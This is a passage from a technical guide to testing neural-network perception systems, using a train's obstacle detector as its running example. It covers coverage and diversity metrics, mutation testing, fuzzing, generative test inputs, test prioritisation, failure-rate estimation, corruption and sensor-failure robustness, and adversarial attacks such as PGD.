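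Other studies are more negative. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined neuron coverage, the original measure, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), they found that raising it can produce less natural inputs and can even coincide with worse fault detection. Guo and colleagues, who surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, still list the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

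Most of this research used adversarial examples to represent failures. A train's detection system is more likely to miss a person because of fog or an unusual posture, so even a strong correlation with adversarial examples would be weak evidence about such failures.

### Measuring variety without the network

Testers can also measure how varied the inputs are without using the network under test. One way is to run the images through a separate, general-purpose image network, which turns each into a list of numbers describing its features. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the diversity of a set is the volume its arrows span. For two arrows of length 1, the squared volume is 1 when they are at right angles and 0.03 when they are 10 degrees apart. An exact duplicate in the set reduces the volume to zero.

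*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) compared three diversity measures with the leading coverage criteria on five networks and four datasets. One diversity measure was a far better indicator of how many faults a test set reveals than the coverage criteria, and took far less time to compute. The study used natural inputs, so its result is more relevant to the train than a correlation with adversarial examples would be.

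Kim and colleagues note that a very diverse test set may consist mostly of unusual cases and leave ordinary ones untested. Measured diversity also depends on which features the image network extracts. A network trained on photographs of pets and furniture may extract nearly the same features from two very different track scenes.

### A score that falls when tests are added

Kim and colleagues examined NLC in detail. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped invent a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but most of the group's objections are easy to check.

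Suppose two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 changes the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5. The larger test set includes everything in the smaller one and may find more failures, yet it gets a lower score.

Adding a test should never lower a coverage score, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. If the score can fall this way, a team can raise it by deleting useful tests, and a drop from one week to the next doesn't necessarily mean the tests have got worse. Neuron coverage and KMNC avoid this problem because a neuron or section stays covered once a test has reached it.

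Because variance can fall, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when a new input raises it. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard image test sets 20 times and ran them through three networks each. For the same images, the lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 10.42% below the highest. A team comparing two test sets could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

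NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell what fraction of the testing is complete. It is supposed to reflect every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in all the networks tested. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which captures the shape of the distribution better. They concede that this would not solve the more basic problems.

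Kim and colleagues' evidence on fault detection is weaker. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a real test set must score higher than a set of slightly altered images that leave the network's answers unchanged. As a counterexample, Kim and colleagues planted 101 artificial faults in an image classifier. The ordinary images detected 44 faults and the altered ones detected 46. This shows that the altered images were useful, but a difference of two faults is too small to show that they were better.

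### Planting faults on purpose

In mutation testing, engineers make faulty copies of a network, called mutants, and check whether the tests can distinguish each one from the original. Mutants that the tests distinguish are "killed", and the share killed is the mutation score. This score is closer to what testers want to know than the number of active neurons.

Mutation operators are the rules for making mutants. DeepCrime, a tool based on studies of real faults, changes the data or the training code, while DeepMutation++ changes the trained network.

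| What the operator changes | Examples | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | wrong labels, deleted examples, added noise | yes |
| Training code and settings | different loss function, batch size or activation function | yes |
| Trained network | noise on weights, a silenced neuron, a removed layer | no |

To check the train's test set, engineers could delete all snowy frames from the training data and retrain the network. If this mutant scores as highly as the original on the test set, either the test set contains too little snow or the network did not need those frames.

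In conventional software, one differing output is enough to kill a mutant. This rule doesn't work for neural networks, because training starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same correct program produce networks that fail on different images. Suppose engineers train the original five times, and the resulting networks miss 9, 12, 10, 14 and 11 of 1,000 obstacles. Five copies of a mutant trained with some wrong labels miss 13, 10, 15, 12 and 16. The mutant does worse than the original in the first pair of runs but better in the second. On average it misses two more obstacles, but by a standard significance test, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time, so the test set has not killed the mutant.

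For single inputs, researchers use a killing probability, the share of training runs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong. If this happens for a frame in three of five runs, that frame's killing probability is 0.6.

### Which mutants resemble real faults

A high mutation score is reassuring only if the mutants behave like the faults that developers actually make. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested this on 86 real faults for which a corrected version existed. They mutated the corrected versions, trained everything five times, and compared killing probabilities for mutant and real fault across all test inputs:

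coupling = sum of the smaller probabilities / sum of the mutant's probabilities

similarity = sum of the smaller probabilities / sum of the larger probabilities

Suppose three frames have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 for the real fault. The smaller probabilities from each frame add up to 0.8, the larger ones to 2.0, and the mutant's to 1.2. Coupling is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and similarity is 0.8/2.0, or 0.4. Most of what detects the mutant also detects the fault, but the third frame detects only the fault.

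Retrained mutants were more realistic, with the highest typical similarity to 64 of the 86 faults, counting ties in their favour. But similarity was low for both kinds, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for the individual retraining operators and below 0.20 for the others. Mutants resembled faults in the training data even less than faults in the code, which is a problem for a team mainly concerned about wrong labels. Adding, duplicating or removing whole layers of a trained network produced the least realistic mutants.

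Mutation testing takes much longer with realistic mutants. In a comparison on one small digit classifier, it took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, looked for retrained mutants that engineers could leave out. They scored each mutant on realism and on resistance, which is high when few tests kill the mutant and those tests kill few others. They kept only the operator settings for which at least a quarter of the mutants scored at or above the median on both.

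This cut the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194 (55.6%) on a collection of faults not used for the selection, while median quality barely changed. The share that scored well on both counts rose from 22% to 27%. The gain is modest, because a random half would also have roughly kept the medians. The retained operators include deleting or mislabelling some of the training data and changing the batch size. The dropped ones include changing the number of training rounds and removing activation functions.

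Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, tried to avoid retraining altogether. They trained a second neural network on 25,252 pairs of original networks and retrained mutants to predict how a planted fault would change the weights. On 12 real faults, its mutants were significantly more realistic than those of DeepMutation++, but not significantly more realistic than random weight changes of the same size, so much of the benefit may come from getting the size right. The method has been tried only on small, simple networks, not on anything like a camera-based obstacle detector.

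### Choosing a measure, and when to stop

Counts based on the operational domain are still better than neuron coverage for finding missing situations, because testers can't tell what to film to activate a neuron that was never active. Neuron coverage takes little enough compute to use as a rough check, but only an unexpectedly low value deserves attention.

Diversity is the better-supported choice when a team must pick a fixed number of frames from many recordings. Surprise values can help find individual frames unlike the training data. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, these values separated adversarial from ordinary images even where surprise coverage did not. NLC may still be useful for steering automatic test generation, as Kim and colleagues accept, but a team should not use it to compare test sets without fixing the order of the inputs.

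Mutation testing is suited to checking whether a finished test set would detect a badly trained network. Retraining networks to create mutants is worth the computing time before an important release, and mutants made by changing the weights directly can serve for quick checks between such releases. Surviving mutants are more informative than the mutation score, because each points to a specific fault that the tests may miss.

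A team cannot use any of these measures to determine when to stop testing. Neuron coverage can reach 100% after two tests or stay below 100% after thousands, depending on the network and the threshold. NLC has no maximum, and surprise coverage depends on a limit the user chooses. Even a perfect mutation score covers only the faults someone thought to plant, and some mutants cannot be killed because the change did not affect the network's behavior.

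The train's failure target has to determine when testing stops, and that target requires 30,000 encounters without a miss. Frames chosen for diversity or surprise should not count towards that total, because they would make unusual scenes too common. They belong in a separate set for finding faults.

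## Generating tests and choosing which to label

A fault-finding set needs scenes that cameras rarely record, such as a person lying between the rails at dusk. Engineers can create these scenes by altering recorded frames in ways that should not change the correct answer, mutating frames at random, searching a simulator for dangerous situations, or having a generative model draw new pictures. These methods produce thousands of tests, but people still have to check many of them, and their time is the main expense.

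### Altering a frame without altering the answer

A metamorphic relation is a rule linking the outputs for two related inputs. Testers can use it even if they don't know the right answer for either input. For the train, one such relation is that light fog must not make a detected obstacle vanish. Testers apply it as follows:

1. Run the network on a recorded frame and list the obstacles it reports.
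2. Add light fog to the frame with image software.
3. Run the network on the foggy frame.
4. Flag the pair if an obstacle from the list is missing.

The word "light" needs a number. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the software blends each pixel with the grey of the fog according to its distance d:

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × fog grey, where t = e^(−βd)

With β = 1 per kilometre, visibility is about three kilometres. A person 760 metres away, the farthest at which the network must spot people, keeps 47% of their contrast with the background, so the relation is reasonable. With β = 10 per kilometre, visibility drops to 300 metres, and a person even 480 metres away keeps less than 1% of their contrast. Nobody could see the person in that picture, so the relation no longer holds.

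A test can wrongly fail the network if it requires an obstacle reported in one frame to appear in the next, on the grounds that the train is now three metres closer. A person can step clear of the rails between the two frames, and the network is then right to stop reporting an obstacle. A more reliable test uses three frames. If the network reports an obstacle in the first and third frames but not the second, all within a fifth of a second, it has almost certainly missed the obstacle in the second.

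Even a sound metamorphic relation checks only whether the network's outputs are consistent. If the network misses a person in both the clear and the foggy frame, the pair passes. If it labels a shadow as a person in the clear frame but not in the foggy one, testers get a false alarm.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a loop of random changes. Guo and colleagues describe the usual version for neural networks, which for the train would work like this:

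1. Pick a recorded frame, the seed, from a pool.
2. Change it slightly, for example by blurring it or raising the contrast.
3. Discard the result if it differs too much from the seed.
4. Run the network, and save the frame as a possible failure if the answer has changed.
5. If the frame raises a coverage score, add it to the pool as a new seed.
6. Repeat until coverage reaches a set level or the computing budget runs out.

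The limit in step 3 is meant to keep the picture meaningful. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) let pixels change by any amount if only a small share of them change. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the full brightness range.

This rule would fail on the train. In a frame of two million pixels, a 1% limit lets the program change 20,000 pixels freely, while a person 11 pixels high covers perhaps 50. The program could paint ballast over the person and, when the network no longer reports anyone, wrongly save the frame as a failure. A better rule would protect the pixels that show the obstacle, but someone would have to mark them first.

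### Searching a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can describe a scene with a short list of numbers, such as the height of the sun, the density of the fog, the brightness of a person's clothes and where the person stands. A search program then looks for combinations that bring the train close to an accident:

1. Create some random scenes and drive the simulated train through each.
2. Score each scene by its safety margin, which is the distance at which the network first reports the person minus the 480 metres the train needs to stop.
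3. Keep the scenes with the smallest margins.
4. Make new scenes by combining their values and adding small random changes.
5. Repeat until the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

Suppose the network first detects the person at 700, 560 and 490 metres in three scenes. The margins are 220, 80 and 10 metres, so the program builds its next scenes mainly from the last two. If the network first detects the person at 450 metres in one of the new scenes, the margin is −30 metres and the train hits the person. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five settings would take 100,000 runs, and a search usually needs far fewer.

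A simulator can also test the whole system, so that each braking decision changes what the camera records next. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) point out that a model's errors on single images are a poor guide to failures of the vehicle it drives.

### Drawing new scenes with generative models

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Small changes to the vector can alter pose, lighting or background, so a program can explore varied images without anyone building a simulator. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the following procedure:

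1. Draw a picture of a chosen class and check that the network classifies it correctly.
2. Make 25 variants by adding random noise to the latent vector.
3. Score each picture as the network's confidence in the chosen class minus its highest confidence in any other class.
4. Stop if a score is negative, because the network has then chosen another class.
5. Otherwise keep the ten lowest-scoring variants, combine and alter them to get back to 25, and return to step 3, for up to 250 rounds. If the best score has not changed, double the noise.

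For example, if the network rates a picture 62% person and 30% signal post, the picture scores 0.32. If it rates a later variant 44% person and 47% signal post, the score is −0.03 and the program saves the variant as a failure.

### When the test is wrong

A saved picture reveals a real failure only if it still shows a person. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the task. A test can therefore go wrong by showing nothing recognisable, or by showing something that no longer matches the intended label. The search makes both problems worse because it rewards pictures that lower the network's confidence in "person", and an easy way to do that is to make the picture look less like a person.

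Maryam and colleagues had 364 people assess the pictures, two for each. These are the results for a diffusion model, the kind behind many current image generators, with the larger of two noise settings:

| Task | Apparent failures | Both assessors found valid | Valid and still the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 87 | 54 | 37 |
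| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

On house numbers, only 4 of 95 apparent failures were confirmed as real, so a team that counted all 95 would have badly misjudged its network. The results for pizzas were much better, perhaps because a pizza can change a lot and still be recognizable, while a few strokes can turn one digit into another.

Riccio and Tonella used 220 assessors and found that five older generators also produced valid pictures that no longer matched their labels. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number pictures kept their label. One generator, Sinvad, turned a 5 into a 1 in one picture. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the intended digit.

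To automate this checking, testers usually train a second network to compress and rebuild images like those in the training data, and reject any picture that it rebuilds badly. Riccio and Tonella tried two such validators, which agreed with people 78% of the time. Both rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from one generator, although people accepted 61% of them. In tests on a set of ordinary photographs, both accepted every picture from Sinvad, but people rejected 40%. For the train, a validator trained on summer footage might reject realistic snow scenes, which are the tests the team is missing. Such validators also don't check whether the label is still right.

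Assessors accept more generated tests when the generator is kept close to its typical output. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that two assessors accepted 11 of 25 digit tests without this restriction, and 80% at the best setting. The sample is small, and the restriction makes the tests less likely to show the rare situations testers want. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets assessors answer "unsure" and reports how often they do. That option would suit the train, because a shape that people cannot identify may still be a good reason to brake.

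### From the simulator to the track

Simulated scenes have correct labels, but their images and physics only approximate reality. According to the review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that is too benign hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one with unrealistic flaws produces false alarms that waste engineers' time. More realistic images alone do not make the test results more reliable. Of the 235 studies it covers, only 61 measured more than one kind of agreement with reality, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour.

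Stocco and colleagues ran the same tests on a 1:16 scale car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy with matching camera settings. Three networks steered each car around a track. Their steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable between the physical and simulated cars, yet the paths the cars took differed. Corrupting the camera images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in simulation, while the simulator overstated the failures caused by adversarial examples. A simulator can therefore understate or overstate failures for the same car depending on the test, so no single correction factor will fix its results.

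*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four kinds of test to find out why simulated and real results differ: a full simulation, a real small car fed with simulated images, a real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its live sensor data, and fully real tests. Differences in sensor data affected behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. Inserting virtual obstacles into real sensor data came closest to the real tests. A train could be tested the same way, by running it on an empty line while software adds a person to the live camera picture, though the software would have to reproduce how the lens and the haze blur someone 600 metres away.

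Both experiments used small cars at low speed, so their numbers don't carry over to a train, and the team needs its own comparison. Suppose it runs 200 scenes with dummies on a test track and rebuilds them in the simulator. The network fails in 20 scenes on the track. In the simulator, it fails in 12 of those 20 and in 18 others. The simulator missed 40% of the real failures, and 60% of the failures in the simulator did not occur on the track.

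The track tests also have to match the task. *SynRailObs* (2025), a synthetic dataset of railway obstacles, comes with real test images from an 80-metre-long site in Chengdu that has rain and smog machines. Good results there would be encouraging, but they would be little evidence of how well a system detects people more than 480 metres away.

### Ranking frames by uncertainty, surprise and diversity

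Recorded frames avoid the reality gap but arrive without labels. If the team can afford 1,000 labels, it wants to spend them on frames the network probably got wrong. The cheapest clue is the network's own uncertainty. DeepGini, a score that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the network gives to each class:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose the network rates one frame 90% person, 5% signal post and 5% clear track. The frame's score is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or 0.185. The network rates another frame 50%, 40% and 10%, which gives 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01), or 0.58. The second frame goes to the labellers first because its score is higher.

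Ranking by uncertainty misses mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. If the network rates the grey tarpaulin 99% clear track and 1% obstacle, the frame's DeepGini score is only 0.02 and it goes to the bottom of the list. Ranking by surprise may catch it, because a frame's activations can be unusual even when the network is confident.

Either ranking can waste labels on near-duplicates. At ten frames a second, the 100 most uncertain frames may all show the same man beside the same bridge. To avoid this, the team can take the highest-ranked frame, skip all frames that closely resemble it, take the next remaining frame, and continue until it has as many frames as it can label. With video, taking only one or two frames per encounter removes much of the repetition.

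### Simple scores against elaborate ones

Researchers usually compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For N inputs with M failures:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

If a ranking of ten frames puts the only two failures in positions 1 and 3, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 85%. A random order averages 50%.

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings on four datasets, training 100 networks for each. DeepGini beat neuron coverage and surprise, as its inventors had reported, but did no better than the simplest score, one minus the highest probability. On handwritten digits both reached 98.2%, and on small colour photographs they reached 70.9% and 70.8%. The best surprise measure reached 92.5% and 61.2%, and took over 17 minutes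 on the digits, compared with about a second for the other two. Neuron coverage often did no better than a random order.

The choice matters even less for a network with only two answers, such as "obstacle" and "clear". DeepGini then equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the higher probability. Both this and 1 − p fall steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so the two scores put the frames in the same order. Weiss and Tonella report identical figures for both scores on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

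Their study also corrected a bias in the original experiments, which had used adversarial examples as the difficult inputs. Such attacks often stop changing an image once another class scores slightly higher, which leaves the network uncertain, so DeepGini finds the failure easily. With more realistic corruptions of the digits, DeepGini's APFD dropped from over 98% to about 88%.

Four years later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, tested 23 existing methods and again found that the elaborate ones had no consistent advantage over simple uncertainty. Their own method, DuFP, ranked first in 14 of 18 settings. It uses the network's late-layer activations to measure how close a rival class comes to the predicted one and how far the input lies from training examples of the predicted class. On unaltered test sets, it beat the best simple score by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage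 points. The gains were much larger on some adversarial sets, where simple scores did little better than chance. These results are promising for finding confident mistakes, but they come from the method's inventors and cover only classification. Until others replicate them on detection tasks, a team can reasonably start with the simple score and add a check for surprise.

### Estimating a failure rate from selected frames

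Hu, Guo and colleagues define two goals for test selection in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*. Testers who want to find failures need the subset on which the network performs worst, while those who want to estimate performance need a subset on which its performance matches that on the whole collection.

Suppose the train has recorded 100,000 frames, far enough apart to be independent. The network is uncertain about 5,000 of them and gets 10% of these wrong. It is confident about the other 95,000 and gets 0.1% wrong. That makes 500 + 95 = 595 failures, a rate of about 0.6%. If the team labels 900 uncertain frames and 100 confident ones, it will find about 90 failures in 1,000 labels. Reporting a 9% failure rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of about 15.

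Importance weighting corrects this by giving less weight to frames that the selection favoured:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p/q over all failures found

Here n is the number of labelled frames, p is a frame's chance of selection in a uniform random draw, and q is its chance under the method used. For an uncertain frame, p is 1/100,000 and q is 0.9/5,000, so its weight, p/q, is 0.056. For a confident frame, q is 0.1/95,000 and the weight is 9.5. The 90 uncertain failures contribute 90 × 0.056/1,000, or 0.5%. The 100 confident frames contain 0.1 failures on average, which contribute the remaining 0.1%.

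The estimate is right on average but unstable. In about nine tests out of ten, the team finds no confident failure and reports 0.5%. In most of the others it finds one, which raises the estimate by 0.95 percentage points to 1.45%. Labelling 500 frames from each group would reduce that increase to 0.19 points.

Weighting also requires every frame to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the team takes only the 1,000 most uncertain frames, q is zero for all the others, and no weight can correct for failures among them. Pictures from a generative model have a similar problem, because nobody knows how often such scenes occur on the line.

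For the train's target of one miss in 10,000 encounters, weighting barely reduces the number of encounters the team must test. If the network is confident in 95% of encounters, the team must show that confident misses alone occur in no more than one in 10,000 of all encounters. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 28,500 confident encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 encounters in a purely random test.

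## Measuring robustness to corrupted, missing and hostile inputs

A failure rate estimated from recorded frames holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. Robustness tests measure how much that rate rises when something disturbs the input. Each kind of disturbance needs its own test: natural corruption such as fog or blur, a move to a new line or camera, a failed sensor, and changes that an attacker has designed to make the network err.

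Testers measure robustness to attacks differently from robustness to corrupted or missing inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a network is likely to meet. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change within a small limit. A network can have high average accuracy even if nearly every image has a small change that would cause an error.

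### Fog, blur and noise

To test for corruption, engineers take a labelled test set, add each corruption at several strengths with image software, and record the network's error rate each time. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. They include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the score compares the network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

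corruption error = sum of the network's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Here is a small version with invented error rates for two corruptions, in per cent:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, network | 12 | 16 | 22 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
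| Fog, baseline | 42 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 78 | 300 |
| Blur, network | 14 | 22 | 34 | 48 | 62 | 180 |
| Blur, baseline | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 300 |

The corruption error is 120/300, or 40%, for fog and 180/300, or 60%, for blur, so the mCE is 50%.

A network can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. To correct for this, testers subtract the clean error rate from every entry before dividing. If the network gets 8% of clean images wrong and the baseline 35%, the relative error for blur is (180 − 40)/(300 − 175), or 112%. The network still makes fewer mistakes than the baseline on blurred images, but blur increases its error rate more. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a popular later classifier, had an mCE of 76.7% but was no more robust than AlexNet relative to its clean accuracy.

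The plain average gives frosted glass as much weight as fog. A railway team should weight each corruption by how often it occurs on the line and state its strength in physical units such as visibility in metres.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how often a network changes its answer between successive, slightly different frames. If its answer for one man changes 12 times in 100 frames, the flip probability is 12/99, or about 12%. This test needs no correct labels, and it measures the kind of instability that contributed to the Tempe accident.

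### How current networks fare

Large pretrained networks now handle the classic corruptions well. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with seven billion weights, trained on unlabelled images. The network scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1, and the other large networks tested scored between 22.7 and 40.0.

These scores may partly reflect familiarity with the distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the huge collections of web images used for training already contain blur, noise and compression, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how networks cope with the unexpected. They built six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as replacing an image with a mosaic of other pictures. Networks differed far more in accuracy on these than on older benchmarks. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human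 observers, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image.

People did better in an experiment without a time limit. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns. Six participants averaged over 93% accuracy at every pattern strength. At the highest strength, even the best of five networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. Whether networks match people's accuracy therefore depends on the distortion and the viewing time.

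Equipment on a train may only have room for a small network. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small image classifiers that were sped up by processing fewer pieces of each image. On a newer set of corruptions at the highest severity, both got 66% to 70% of images right under one kind of smooth noise but only 18% to 19% under a sparkle effect, a difference that an average across corruptions would hide.

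In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large networks from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They applied mild, ordinary edits to the images, such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustments. The edits changed the numbers enough that Liu and colleagues judged the networks generally non-robust, and classification based on the numbers became less accurate.

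*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images are fairly robust to many common corruptions, though noise, blur and snow affect them more. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds that robustness in such models does not simply increase with size, so a team cannot choose a robust one by its number of weights.

### A new line or a new camera

Distribution shift means live inputs differ systematically from the training data. To test how well a network handles it, engineers train without data from a whole line, season or camera type, then test on the data they left out. With four lines, they can train four times, leaving out a different line each time, and treat the worst result as a warning about how the network might perform on a fifth.

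Networks with similar accuracy on familiar images can differ greatly in accuracy on unfamiliar ones. With a simple classifier trained on top, DINOv3 got 88.4% of the usual ImageNet validation images right and DINOv2 got 87.3%. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, DINOv3 got 79.0% right and DINOv2 got 66.4%, which widened the gap from about one point to nearly 13.

If a team changes the line and the camera at the same time, it cannot tell which one caused a drop in detection rate. A better test is to mount the old and new cameras side by side on one train. Suppose they record 2,000 encounters, and the network detects 1,960 obstacles with both cameras, 28 only with the old one, 8 only with the new one and 4 with neither. The network detects 20 fewer obstacles with the new camera, a drop of one percentage point. If the cameras were equally good, the 36 encounters with different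 results would split about 18 to 18, with a standard deviation of 3. A split of 28 to 8 is more than three standard deviations away from that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Sensors that drop out, freeze or slip out of line

To test for sensor failure, engineers replay recordings from all sensors but delete, freeze, delay or shift the data from one of them. Much of the published evidence comes from cars that combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, compare such detectors using mean average precision, or mAP, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms:

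| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar data removed | Camera views removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |

TransFusion, SparseFusion and MoME have similar scores when both the cameras and lidar work. Without lidar, TransFusion and SparseFusion score zero, even though their cameras still work. TransFusion uses lidar data to select the relevant parts of the images, so it cannot use the images alone. MoME has separate parts for camera, lidar and combined data, and its developers trained it to handle sensor failures.

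Randomly removing a sensor during training also helps. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained this way kept 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. It concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but an average score cannot support this because it does not show which objects the detector stopped detecting. The relative importance of the sensors may also differ on a train, where the camera has to detect people at distances where lidar returns few points.

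Misaligned data can do as much damage as missing data. A lidar takes time to complete a scan, so software shifts the measured points to correct for the vehicle's movement. Thai and colleagues report that errors in this correction cut the mAP of BEVFusion, another widely used detector, from 68.5 to 27.6, and that of MoME from 71.2 to 41.8.

MoME did even worse with crosstalk, in which interference between lidars creates false points. Its mAP dropped to 10.8, below the 42.4 it reached with no lidar. A team that tests only for missing sensors would not discover this weakness. BEVFusion still scored 67.3 with crosstalk, though the two tests used different mixes of severity.

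Thai and colleagues did not test a frozen camera, which may be the most dangerous failure for the train. A frozen picture of clear track is sharp and ordinary, so a network that processes each frame separately will keep classifying the track as clear with high confidence. At 100 kilometres an hour, the train travels 278 metres in ten seconds. Engineers can test this failure by freezing a replay just before an obstacle comes into view and checking whether the train still brakes in time. The network will almost certainly miss the obstacle, so the test is of the surrounding software, which can detect the freeze by comparing successive frames, because live images always differ slightly.

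### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial test needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The usual limit, ε, applies to every pixel value separately:

largest change to any pixel value ≤ ε

On ImageNet, researchers usually set the limit ε to 4/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by up to four of its 255 steps. People can hardly see such a change. Another kind of limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels by more if the others change by less.

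Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for the most harmful change within the limit. For each pixel, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the loss, the measure of how wrong the network's answer is. It moves every pixel one small step α in the harmful direction, brings back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats:

new image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient of the loss))

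With a limit of four shades and a step of two, a pixel that starts at 120 might go to 122 and then 124. The next step would take it to 126, but clipping brings it back to 124.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every input by 4/255, or about 0.0157, in the direction that increases the neuron's weighted sum will raise that sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0157, or 1.57. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.016, a hundred times less. A network can therefore tolerate visible noise and still fail under an almost invisible attack.

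### Weak attacks and inflated scores

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack, because a better attack might find more failures. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit, because it counts only the images proven to be classified correctly under every allowed attack.

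Early defences often looked strong because the attacks used to test them were weak. A one-step attack moves every pixel by the full ε at once. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that networks trained on one-step attacks could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to calculate the change, and the networks had learned to infer the label from the pattern of the change. Other defences made the gradient uninformative, for example by rounding pixel values. PGD then moved pixels in useless directions and found few failures, although harmful changes still existed.

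Running an attack for more steps does not necessarily fix a weak evaluation. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that one network's robust accuracy was 33.2% after 20 steps of PGD and 32.9% after 100. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, lowered accuracy to 28.8%.

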